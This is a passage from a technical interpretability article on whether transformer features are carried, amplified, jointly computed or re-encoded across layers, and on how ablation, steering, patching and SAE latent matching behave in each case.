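| The earlier layer writes along another direction | Computed in steps, or re-encoded | Jointly computed along several directions, or unrelated |

Comparing directions isn't enough, as the lower right cell shows. Two layers could write their parts of a feature along perpendicular directions, and a later component could add the parts together when it reads them. The two directions would then differ, as in a computation in steps, but neither layer would use the other's output. To tell this case from two unrelated features, we have to look at the component that reads both directions.

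A layer's contribution can also depend only partly on what is already in the stream. For example, a layer might add 1 unit because of the word "rude" and another half unit because the stream already contains negative sentiment. It would then be partly computing the feature jointly with other layers and partly amplifying it. A layer might also add less when the feature is already strong.

### Are there clear instances in trained models?

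A clear instance of cross-layer superposition would have to meet four conditions. At least two layers would contribute to the same feature on the same inputs. The components that use the feature would need more than one of these contributions. Each later contribution would stay about the same if its layer could no longer read the earlier ones. Finally, the neurons of any single layer would not be enough to determine whether the feature is present. Without this last condition, the layers might only be writing redundant copies of a feature that each can compute alone.

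The closest trained example seems to be a toy model in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The network has to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at a time. It has a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and two MLPs with 25 neurons each. For every neuron and every input, the researchers multiplied how strongly the neuron reads that input by how strongly it affects the matching output. For single functions, neurons in both MLPs had large products.

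The researchers then tried to split the trained weights into components that each compute one function. The components spanned both MLPs, but more of them mixed two functions than in a version of the model with one MLP. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applied a later method to this model and to a second one, which has to compute 102 functions with 51 neurons in three MLPs.

This toy model shows that training can spread the work of computing one function over several layers, but it doesn't show that the layers work in parallel. The network reads output $i$ from the same direction in the stream where input $i$ enters. If $x_i$ is 1 and the first MLP adds 0.4, a neuron in the second MLP that reads this direction will usually receive 1.4. Such a network mixes joint computation with amplification. The seven-layer construction avoids this by keeping inputs and outputs in separate subspaces.

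The toy model may also have little to do with superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests that the solution depends less on sparse inputs than it should if the model were computing in superposition. The single-MLP version's advantage over simple baselines later turned out to come from a mixing term introduced by the residual connection, not from neurons shared among functions.

Trained networks may not use the pairwise-AND construction. The theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, so most neurons ignore most inputs, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of the same task. However, Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs, meaning that each AND can be computed with small error as a weighted sum of the MLP's neurons. If this roughly holds for the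 MLPs of an untrained transformer, every layer starts with weak versions of many useful features, and training could strengthen the useful neurons in several layers at once.

For language models, nobody seems to have published an example that meets all the conditions. Lindsey and colleagues found features that form gradually over many layers, but they point out that one layer could have produced such a feature and the next amplified it. They think we would need to analyze the circuits to tell which happened.

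It is also unknown how many features a model could compute this way. Shi and colleagues note that the existing limits on superposition apply to a representation of a given width, such as the stream at one layer. To extend these limits to a feature spread over several layers, one would first have to define the joint representation. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for this setting.

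The nearest result is an estimate in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which corrects the earlier calculation by Apollo Research, where errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. If each small circuit has $d$ neurons per layer and at most $z$ circuits are active at once, a network with $D$ neurons per layer can hold about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

circuits, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of circuits. But this network has no residual stream, and every circuit runs in step with the network's layers, so the estimate doesn't cover a step that several layers share.

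The largest errors in that construction appear only from the second layer on. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the leaked signals add noise to the next layer's computation. The seven-layer example avoids this because no layer reads another's output, but the problem would arise if later layers used the 21 pairs as inputs. Spreading a computation across layers also takes up space in the stream, because the inputs have to stay there until the last contributing layer has read them, and the unfinished results occupy additional directions.

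## What does an edit at one layer change in each case?

An ablation after layer $L$ sets the feature score to zero at that point, but the later layers keep adding to the stream. What remains of the feature after a later layer $M$ is whatever layers $L+1$ to $M$ contribute in the edited model. If $c_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$ in the normal run and $c'_k$ its contribution after the edit, the normal score has three parts:

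$$s_M = s_L + \sum_{k=L+1}^{M} c'_k + \sum_{k=L+1}^{M} (c_k - c'_k).$$

The first part was already in the stream at the time of the edit. The second is what later layers write regardless of the edit, and the third is what they write only because they read the feature or something derived from it. Ablation removes the first and third parts and leaves the second. This breakdown follows from how the parts are defined and holds for any transformer with a single residual stream, but predicting how much remains after ablation requires an assumption about how later layers respond to the score.

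### A formula for what remains

The simplest assumption is a straight line. Let layer $k$ contribute $b_k + g_k s_{k-1}$, where $b_k$ is a fixed amount for the given text and the gain $g_k$ is what the layer adds per unit of the score it reads. The normal run and the edited run then follow the same rule,

$$s_k = (1+g_k)\,s_{k-1} + b_k,$$

from different starting points. Right after the edit they differ by $s_L$. Each later layer multiplies this difference by $1+g_k$, while the fixed amounts cancel. The score that remains after layer $M$ is therefore

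$$s'_M = s_M - s_L \prod_{k=L+1}^{M} (1+g_k).$$

For a carried feature, the later gains and fixed amounts are all zero, so $s_M$ equals $s_L$ and the ablation leaves nothing. An amplified feature has positive gains but no fixed amounts, so the ablation again leaves nothing, because the later layers multiply what they read and they now read zero. For a jointly computed feature, the gains are zero and the product is 1, so the ablation leaves $s_M - s_L$, which is everything the later layers add.

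We need two scores to track a re-encoded feature, one along its old direction and one along its new direction. In the restaurant example, layer 4 moves the feature from $v$ to $w$. If we ablate $v$ after layer 2 or 3, layer 4 has nothing to re-encode, and both scores end at zero. If we ablate $v$ after layer 4, nothing changes, because the score along $v$ is already zero and the ablation doesn't affect the 4 units along $w$.

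When the model computes a feature over several layers, the score along $v$ is zero until layer 4 derives the feature from $u$. Ablating $v$ before layer 4 therefore removes nothing, and layer 4 still adds the full 4 units, while ablating $v$ after layer 4 removes all of them.

The product in the formula also appears in Khemais's *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), which uses a product of amplifying and attenuating factors to bound the effect of a small change in a deep network. According to the paper, whether that product typically grows or shrinks in trained models is an empirical question.

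Gains can also be negative, as with the erasing heads in GELU-4L. An extreme case is a layer that tops the score up to 4, with $b_k = 4$ and $g_k = -1$. If the score is already 4, the layer adds nothing, and the feature looks carried. If an ablation sets the score to 0, the layer writes all 4 units back. A flat profile therefore doesn't guarantee that an ablation will fully remove the feature.

Some evidence suggests that the straight line is a reasonable approximation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models from different families as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to the values they take on a matching statement of the opposite kind. At each step, they measured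 how much 81 later units (neurons and similar directions) contributed to the verdict.

For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution depended reliably on the signal from the earlier neurons. A line fitted to three of the steps predicted two others with a median error of 9 per cent of the unit's range. The line's intercept represents the part of a unit's output that does not depend on this signal, and its slope represents how the output changes with the signal. Sixteen of the 68 units reinforced the signal and 52 opposed it, but Ahmad and colleagues caution that this ratio reflects how they chose the units. The lines describe effects on the verdict, not on a feature score, and the relationship flattens outside the range of natural values.

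### One profile, two outcomes

Suppose a feature's score is 2 after layer 4, 3 after layer 5, 4.5 after layer 6 and 6.75 after layer 7, so layers 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 1.5 and 2.25. These numbers are equally consistent with an amplified feature, where each layer reads the score and adds half of it, and a jointly computed feature, where each layer adds its amount because of different evidence in the text.

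| | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, either case | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Amplified, ablation after layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jointly computed, ablation after layer 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Jointly computed, ablation after layer 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Jointly computed, ablation after layer 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |

Ablating the amplified feature after layer 4 removes it from all later layers. Ablating the jointly computed feature at the same point leaves 4.75 of its 6.75 units, or about 70 per cent. Ablating it after layer 5 leaves 56 per cent, and after layer 6, 33 per cent. Dilution hardly affects these percentages because it shrinks the normal score and the remaining score by nearly the same proportion.

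Whether an edit at one layer is partial therefore depends on what layers 5 to 7 would have written if the score had been zero. Seeing a feature at many layers, or even seeing it grow from layer to layer, isn't enough to determine this.

Mixtures of the two cases give results in between. If each layer's gain is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and fixed amounts make up the rest of its contribution, an ablation after layer 4 leaves $6.75 - 2 \times 1.25^3 \approx 2.84$ units, or 42 per cent. This is more than half of the 70 per cent left in the purely joint case, although half of every contribution came from reading the score, because the layers also amplify what other layers write after the edit.

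The remainder also depends on where the model uses the feature. Suppose one component in layer 6 reads the score after layer 5, and another in layer 8 reads it after layer 7. A single ablation after layer 4 removes an amplified feature for both. No single ablation does this for the jointly computed feature, because a later edit removes more of the contributions but affects fewer of the components that use them. After an ablation at the end of layer 5, the component in layer 6 reads 0, but the one in layer 8 still reads 3.75. If the ablation comes after layer 7 instead, the component in layer 8 reads 0, but the one in layer 6 has already read the full 3 units.

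A partial change in the score can still have an all-or-nothing effect on behaviour. If the component in layer 8 responds in the same way to any score above 2, an ablation that lowers the score from 6.75 to 4.75 units seems to have no effect. But in the seven-layer network of the previous section, ablating the direction of the pair B–E after layer 3 leaves only half of the score, the half unit from layer 7. This is below the threshold of 0.75, so the component that uses the result no longer detects the pair.

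One shortcut for estimating an ablation's effect is to hold all later outputs at their normal values and subtract only what the edit removes. In the example, this predicts that 4.75 remains in both cases, which is correct for the jointly computed feature but far off for the amplified one. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, analyses the gap between such frozen estimates and the results when later layers recompute. For an ablation that touches several layers, the gap exactly equals the sum of one term per layer plus a cross-layer remainder, which the derivation doesn't show to be small. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, Khemais measured a nonzero interaction between components in three of five instances.

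### Editing too early or too late

Under the formula, one ablation can remove all of a carried feature. The edit can still fail for reasons unrelated to how many layers computed the feature.

Editing more layers can complete a partial edit. An edit can also be made at the wrong layer, either before the feature is present or after the component that uses it has already read it. That edit needs to move to a different layer. If the edit misses the feature because the feature lies along another direction or at another token, it needs to target that direction or token instead.

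The window for an edit can be narrow, as grammatical number in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, shows. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. One attention head in layer 13 is the main component that writes the subject's number to the last token's residual stream, along a single direction. Neurons in the MLPs from layer 13 onwards read this direction and promote verbs of the matching number. The layer 13 MLP has the largest direct effect on the verb, and a single neuron accounts for most of that effect.

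An ablation at the last token after layer 12 would therefore come too early, since the head would write the number afterwards. An ablation after layer 13 would come too late to affect that layer's MLP, the most important component that reads the number. The edit has to fall inside layer 13, between the attention and the MLP. Ferrando and Costa-jussà in effect edited there, by adding the direction to the head's output or subtracting it. Using a direction they had found in English sentences, they reversed the number of the verb the model predicted in Spanish ones.

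Even this edit may be incomplete, because a second head, in layer 17, attends to the subject's noun and also favours the correct verb. If that head brings in the subject's number again, an ablation in layer 13 comes at the right point but removes only part of the number information.

A model often reads a feature at several layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked attention from a marker token to a name and measured how often a model still took a shortcut based on that name. Blocking one layer lowered the rate by at most 41.2 percentage points, less than blocking a window of four layers. Several layers evidently read the name, so editing its representation in the middle of the window would not affect the earlier layers that had already read it.

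Probe accuracy alone is not enough to choose the layer for an edit, because the layer where a probe reads a variable best may not be the one where an edit has the most effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared probe accuracy with the effect of ablation across layers in pretrained models that had received extra training on tasks such as counting open brackets. In all of them, the probe read the variable best several layers after the layer where ablation did the most damage. This pattern would appear if the model read the variable at an earlier layer than the probe did, but Jiang's experiments don't establish the cause.

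### Editing the wrong direction or token

If the feature has drifted to a new direction, an ablation along the old one removes surprisingly little. Let the stream contain $s$ units along $w$, and let an editor ablate a direction $v$ whose cosine with $w$ is $\rho$. The ablation subtracts $\rho s v$, so the score along $w$ falls to

$$s - \rho^2 s = (1-\rho^2)\,s.$$

Removing a direction leaves 19 per cent of the feature if its cosine with the feature's direction is 0.9, and 75 per cent if the cosine is 0.5. In the risk-taking study, steering directions only two layers apart had a cosine of about 0.5. If those directions represent the same content, removing the direction that is right at one layer would remove a quarter of the feature two layers later. The same mismatch affects steering less, because adding $\alpha v$ raises the score along $w$ by $\rho\alpha$, which is half the intended amount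 when $\rho = 0.5$.

Researchers sometimes remove a direction at every layer in case later layers write it again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this with a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model. Such an edit removes contributions along that direction at any layer, but not content that has moved to a different direction.

The direction can also be incomplete at the layer where the researchers found it. Jiang gives a minimal example in which a model stores a variable $y$ twice, as the vector $(y, y)$. A probe may learn to read only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate makes the probe useless, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second. In Jiang's experiments, a probe refitted after the ablation recovered its original accuracy in every setting. Removing directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance had a much larger effect. It reduced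 the two pretrained models' accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent relative to the unedited model, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

The refitted probe is a useful check because it is applied to the edited layer. If it can still detect the feature there, later layers cannot explain why the feature is still present, since they haven't yet added anything.

Attention adds another complication because it copies features between tokens. If attention has already copied the grammatical number of a sentence's subject to other tokens, editing it at the subject's token leaves those copies in place. Each copy is a new contribution to the receiving token's stream. A feature can therefore be carried in the stream at one token but added in parts by several layers at another.

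In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reversed the components of BERT's residual stream along eight directions that encode grammatical number, which should make the model choose the wrong verb form. Before the edit, 91.7 per cent of its verbs were correct. When they edited every token at layer 8, 84.6 per cent were wrong, compared with 42.5 per cent when they edited only the subject.

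The effect of an edit depended on whether the sentence had a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, "admires" also shows that the author is singular. In sentences like this, editing the subject had no effect, even when "admires" was edited too. In sentences without a second clue, editing the subject in layers 0 to 6 made almost every verb wrong.

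In layers 10 to 12, editing every token had no effect when the directions came from the subject's stream. When Hao and Linzen derived the directions from the verb's position instead, an edit at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent. The first edit had also changed the verb's position, so it failed because it used the wrong directions. A researcher who had tried only the first edit might have concluded that the last layers don't use grammatical number.

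*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes a similar false negative in a 12-layer model. Oskin scored what one component writes by its effect on output words, and what a later component reads in terms of the later component's layer. Scored this way, the two seemed unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02. When Oskin scored both in terms of the later component's layer, the correlation was 0.28.

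### Editing an intermediate feature or the final one

When a feature is computed in steps, an edit can target the intermediate feature or the final one. In the example "The Louvre is in the capital of", suppose layer 10 writes Paris, and layers 15 and 18 each read Paris and add 2 units of France.

| Edit | France after layer 18 |
|---|---|
| No edit | 4 |
| Remove France after layer 12 | 4 |
| Remove France after layer 15 | 2 |
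| Remove France after layer 18 | 0 |
| Remove Paris after layer 12 | 0 |
| Remove Paris after layer 15 | 2 |

Layers 15 and 18 compute the France feature jointly, since neither reads the other's contribution. Removing France between them therefore removes only layer 15's contribution. But both layers read the Paris feature, so removing Paris before layer 15 stops both contributions. A one-layer edit can completely remove a jointly computed feature if all the contributing layers read the same intermediate feature and the edit precedes them. Removing Paris also removes anything else the model would have derived from it.

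In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) made edits of this kind on questions such as "Who is the head of state of this person's country?", where the intermediate feature is the country. Shi first inserted the model's own representation of the correct country into the stream at the end of the phrase describing it. In early to middle layers (2 to 10 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), this restored most of the accuracy the model had when the question named the country. In late layers it failed. Attention to the phrase continued to matter until about layer 24, so the model starts reading the country in the middle layers and keeps reading it for many more.

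The second experiment tested facts that a model had learned through further training, for instance that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model could state the new fact but often failed to use it in a two-step question. Replacing the old country's representation with the new one's, at a layer where the model still reads it, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent. The later layers derived the new answer from this edit, without any direct change to the final feature.

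*Hopping Too Late* (2024) offers evidence that models fail some two-step questions because they identify the intermediate entity only at layers that no longer hold the knowledge for the second step. Copying the representation from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer.

If several intermediate features feed into the final one, removing one of them may change the answer instead of erasing it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One set of features works out the last digit, and another the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, but those for a sum near 92 were largely unaffected. The model answered 98 instead of 95.

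### Steering

Steering adds to the feature instead of removing it, so there is no remainder to worry about. In the straight-line model, adding $\alpha$ units after layer $L$ changes the later score to

$$s_M + \alpha \prod_{k=L+1}^{M} (1+g_k).$$

The cases differ in how much an edit changes the final score. In the worked example, adding 2 units after layer 4 raises the jointly computed feature's final score from 6.75 to 8.75. For the amplified feature, the same 2 units grow to 6.75, which doubles the score to 13.5.

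Amplification has a limit, however, because later layers read a normalised stream. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the steered state before the last normalisation as the sum of the original state, the added vector $\alpha v$ and the response of the later layers. They prove that this response stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. With very strong steering, $\alpha v$ is therefore much larger than the other two terms, and the model's predictions no longer depend on the prompt. An amplified feature then behaves almost like a carried one, because the later layers add little compared with $\alpha$.

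Negative steering can compensate for later contributions, but not at every layer. To bring the jointly computed feature to zero after layer 7, an edit after layer 4 must subtract 6.75 units, although only 2 are present there. The scores after layers 4 to 7 are then −4.75, −3.75, −2.25 and 0. Components in layers 5 to 7 therefore read negative values of the feature, so the edit doesn't test what they do when the feature is absent.

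Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change a model's output noticeably, and they suspect that their edits captured only part of the underlying mechanisms. They also warn against adding a direction at every layer, which can count the same effect twice. In the worked example, adding 1 unit after each of layers 4 to 7 raises the jointly computed feature by 4 units but the amplified one by 8.125, because the later layers also amplify the earlier additions.

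Steering with a feature before the model normally writes it is less of a problem than ablating it that early. The feature isn't in the stream yet, so there is nothing to ablate, but an added vector can stay there until a component reads it. The lowest layers may not preserve the vector, though. In Oskin's model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one added in the last third of the layers.

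*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise reports that an injected vector's component along its own direction decays roughly exponentially over later layers, and uses this to help explain why late injections had little effect on the output. But decay should weaken early injections more, because they pass through more layers. The paper's other explanation, that too little processing remains after a late injection, is better. The component along the original direction would also decay if later layers re-encoded the vector.

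*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used steering vectors that improve a model's reasoning, each trained for a different layer. The vectors worked about equally well, but an early vector changed a later layer in a direction nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. Edits that work equally well at many layers therefore don't necessarily act on one feature in the same direction.

### Replacing a value with one from another input

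In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text but replace a value with the one it takes on another text. Patching a feature score after layer $L$ changes it from $s_L$ to the other text's score $t_L$, and the later score becomes

$$s_M + (t_L - s_L) \prod_{k=L+1}^{M} (1+g_k).$$

Here the first text is the negative review from the worked example, and the second is a positive review with the opposite scores, from −2 after layer 4 to −6.75 after layer 7. If the feature is amplified, patching after layer 4 gives −6.75 after layer 7, as in the positive review. If it is jointly computed, the result is −2 + 4.75 = 2.75, because layers 5 to 7 still read the negative review and their contribution outweighs the patched value. Patching after layer 5 gives 0.75, and the result first becomes negative when patching after layer 6, at −2.25. The later layers read a mixture of the two reviews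 that neither review would produce by itself.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that such mixtures affect patching in general. Whichever component is patched, the residual stream carries information from the unpatched text past it, and later layers combine that information with the patched component's output. The measured effect then includes an interaction between the two. The interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and it is small if the two texts barely differ.

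One study ranked attention heads by importance in two ways, by patching values from an altered text into the original and by patching values from the original into the altered text. For subject-verb agreement, where the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 in a task with larger changes, where GPT-2 medium has to work out which person receives something.

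Ablation and patching can disagree even about a carried feature. As Khemais points out, patching changes the output in proportion to the difference between the two texts, whereas ablation changes it in proportion to the feature's absolute level. If plural subjects score 5 and singular ones 3 on a direction for grammatical number, patching a singular value into a plural sentence lowers the score by 2. Ablation lowers it by 5, to 0, which is far below the score of any singular sentence. Ablation in a singular sentence also lowers the score to 0, moving it further from the plural score instead of to the neutral value of 4, the midpoint that Ahmad and colleagues use as zero on their scale.

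The table below assumes an edit at the right token, before any component reads the final feature. For the first, third and fourth rows, the edit comes after the first layer that writes the feature. The added amount is $\alpha$.

| Case and edit | Ablation | Steering | Value from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | Nothing remains | Score rises by $\alpha$ | Score matches the other input |
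| Re-encoded, old direction edited before re-encoding | Nothing remains along either direction | Score along the new direction rises | New direction matches the other input |
| Amplified | Nothing remains | Score rises by more than $\alpha$, within a limit | Score matches the other input |
| Jointly computed | Later contributions remain | Score rises by $\alpha$ | Mixture of the two inputs |
| Re-encoded, old direction edited afterwards | New direction keeps the feature | New direction unchanged | New direction unchanged |
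| Computed in steps, intermediate feature edited before later layers read it | Later layers don't derive the final feature | Final feature changes as far as later layers respond | Later layers derive the other input's final feature |
| Computed in steps, intermediate feature edited after later layers have read it | Final feature remains | Final feature unchanged | Final feature unchanged |
| Computed in steps, final feature edited once complete | Final feature disappears, intermediate one remains | Final score rises by $\alpha$ | Final score matches the other input, intermediate one doesn't |

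## Do features in trained language models stay the same from layer to layer?

The five cases should leave different traces in a trained model. For example, a carried feature should keep its direction from layer to layer, while a re-encoded one should change direction. Researchers look for these traces by matching the latents that SAEs find at different layers, or by predicting a later layer's residual stream from an earlier layer's.

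Both methods show a lot of change between layers, but neither measures how many features are carried in the residual stream and how many are computed by several layers. A match can fail because of the SAEs rather than the model, and a prediction can succeed even for a feature that a later layer has only just computed.

### One dictionary for all layers

Training a single dictionary on all layers removes the need to match features between layers. Yun and colleagues did this with BERT. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to newer models, mainly five from the Pythia family with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, one SAE was trained on the residual stream at all layers, with each layer's vector treated as a separate example. Each latent therefore has one direction and can fire at any layer. In the main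 runs, only the 32 strongest latents could fire on each vector.

On any one token, a latent often fired at a single layer, and that layer differed from token to token. Researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. The vectors at neighbouring layers were similar, especially in larger models.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues turned each latent's activations on a token into a distribution over layers:

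$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})},$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is how strongly latent $j$ fires at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. On average, the variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the variance for the same latent over all its tokens.

This ratio would be 100 per cent for a latent that switched on at layer 3 and stayed equally strong until layer 12 on every token, and zero for one that fired only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. It would be about 3 per cent for a latent that fired equally at layers 3 and 4 on one token, and at layers 9 and 10 on another. The measured values are therefore far below what we would expect if most latents stayed on, but they don't mean that latents last for exactly one layer.

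A latent can also stop activating while its feature is still in the stream. Lawson and colleagues rescaled every vector to the same variance before encoding it, so as the stream grows, a feature with a constant score shrinks relative to the rest and its latent may drop out of the 32 strongest. A latent can also stop activating when its feature changes direction, because the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, which leaves room for separate latents for slightly different directions of one feature.

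Lawson and colleagues tested whether changes in features' directions between layers explained the result. They used a tuned lens, a learned map that translates the stream at each layer into the form it has at the last layer. With the lens, latents were active at somewhat more layers per token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The test doesn't rule out changes in direction, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction and may poorly align features that matter little for that prediction.

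### Matching latents in neighbouring layers

Most researchers train a separate SAE for each layer and link the latents afterwards. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They recorded when each layer's 24,576 latents fired on 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a latent in the next layer. By this strict standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in the later layers about 80 per cent did.

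Some latents persisted across layers. One for the word "panic" had a close counterpart in every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Others seemed to combine earlier latents. A layer 2 latent for mentions of Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 latents did too, one for places in the Baltic region and another for place names, particularly Estonian ones. This is what we would expect if layer 2 computed the feature from intermediate features. In other cases, related latents became more specialised in later layers. A layer 2 latent responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer 4 latent responded only to its use in court cases.

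Balcells and colleagues checked whether the disappearing latents were still in the stream but missed by the next layer's SAE. They examined the part of the stream that the next SAE failed to reconstruct and found no sign of the old latents there. They suggest that these features had split or merged with others. However, their result doesn't show that the model erased the old vectors, because the next SAE could have reconstructed them as sums of several other latents.

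Latents can also be matched by their weights, without running the model on any text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired each latent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B with exactly one latent in another, to minimize the total difference between the SAEs' weights. They scaled the weights by the latents' firing thresholds, which grow with depth, as does the length of the residual stream vector. A language model then compared descriptions of the paired latents. When the matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

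Before layer 10, hardly any pairs had the same description. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs. The average number of latents that fired per token ranged from 59 to 141 across the SAEs for the first six layers. When they chose SAEs with closer averages, the matched latents predicted the next layer's stream much better. At least part of the apparent change in the early layers therefore came from the SAEs.

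*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* also examines which part of a layer a feature comes from. For each latent active after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, the method finds the latent with the most similar direction in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the match in the earlier stream is active, the feature probably passed through unchanged. If the only active matches are in the attention output, the MLP output or both, the layer probably created the feature. If the match in the earlier stream is active along with at least one of the others, the layer probably processed an existing feature.

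In the first six layers, many latents had no active match. The results were fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From about layer 16, a growing share of features came only from the earlier residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came only from the MLP.

The study also removed the matched latents to see whether the later ones switched off. Removing the latent with the most similar direction worked much better than removing a random one of the five most similar, so similarity is evidence of a causal link. Removing one match weakened the later feature less when other matches were also active. This would happen if a layer adds to a feature already in the stream, as with amplified and jointly computed features, because an edit before the layer leaves at least part of the layer's own contribution.

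Whether a feature keeps its direction may also depend on what it represents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that stand for a single token with features that respond to several unrelated things. Between layers 0 and 1, the similarity of the single-token features was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, versus 4.0 for the others. As attention brings in more context, features that depend on it have to change, but a token's identity stays the same.

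### Why a failed match doesn't prove new computation

Even two SAEs trained on the same layer learn partly different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two with larger dictionaries, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others.

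A match rate of 40 per cent between two layers may therefore be no lower than the rate between two SAEs at one layer. We would need to compare the two rates to infer a change in the model. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that all SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Both *Mechanistic Permutability* and the feature-flow study used this collection. The shared seed probably helped them find matches, because SAEs that start with the same directions are more likely to learn similar ones.

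Two SAEs can describe the same subspace even when their latents don't match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents which vary between training runs tend to lie in subspaces that stay the same. In a four-dimensional subspace, for example, two sets of four perpendicular directions can be arranged so that each direction has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other set. If two SAEs each learned one of these sets, they would describe the same subspace, but none of their latents would match. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable latents contribute most to reconstructing the stream and preserving the model's predictions. A match rate that counts all latents equally may therefore exaggerate how much changes.

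The same problem affects a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3 per cent of latents had a match in the neighbouring layer, and concluded that features "rebuilt at every layer" hold the biological content. But re-encoding or differences between the SAEs would also produce few matches by direction, so we can't tell from the low rate alone whether the layers recomputed anything.

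A slow drift in a feature's direction can make matching fail across several layers. Suppose the direction turns by 20 degrees per layer, always in the same plane. Its cosine with the original direction is 0.94 after one layer, 0.77 after two and 0.5 after three. With a matching threshold of 0.7, the feature would match its versions in adjacent layers but not its version three layers later.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare latents by the tokens on which they fire most strongly, weighted by activation, rather than by their directions. For two latents from different layers, they take the residual stream vectors at both sets of tokens from one of the layers, and calculate how far one weighted set of points would have to move to become the other. Two latents can be close by this measure even if their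 directions differ.

A language model judged whether the matched latents had similar meanings:

| SAEs compared | Matched by tokens | Matched by cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 stream, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2 stream, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% |

In the GPT-2 stream, the two methods worked about equally well. In Gemma's MLP outputs, cosine matching missed most of the similar pairs. The SAEs for MLP outputs encode only what a layer adds, not what earlier layers left in the stream. A similar pair in layers 12 and 13 therefore suggests that both MLPs wrote related content. They could have amplified a feature, computed it jointly or re-encoded it, but the second MLP did not leave it unchanged.

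However, similar descriptions are weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. Llama 3.1, for example, had three different latents for "references to coffee". Cao and colleagues also replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction error. For the neighbouring Gemma layers, the error was almost the same for both methods, so this test doesn't confirm the large advantage of matching by tokens.
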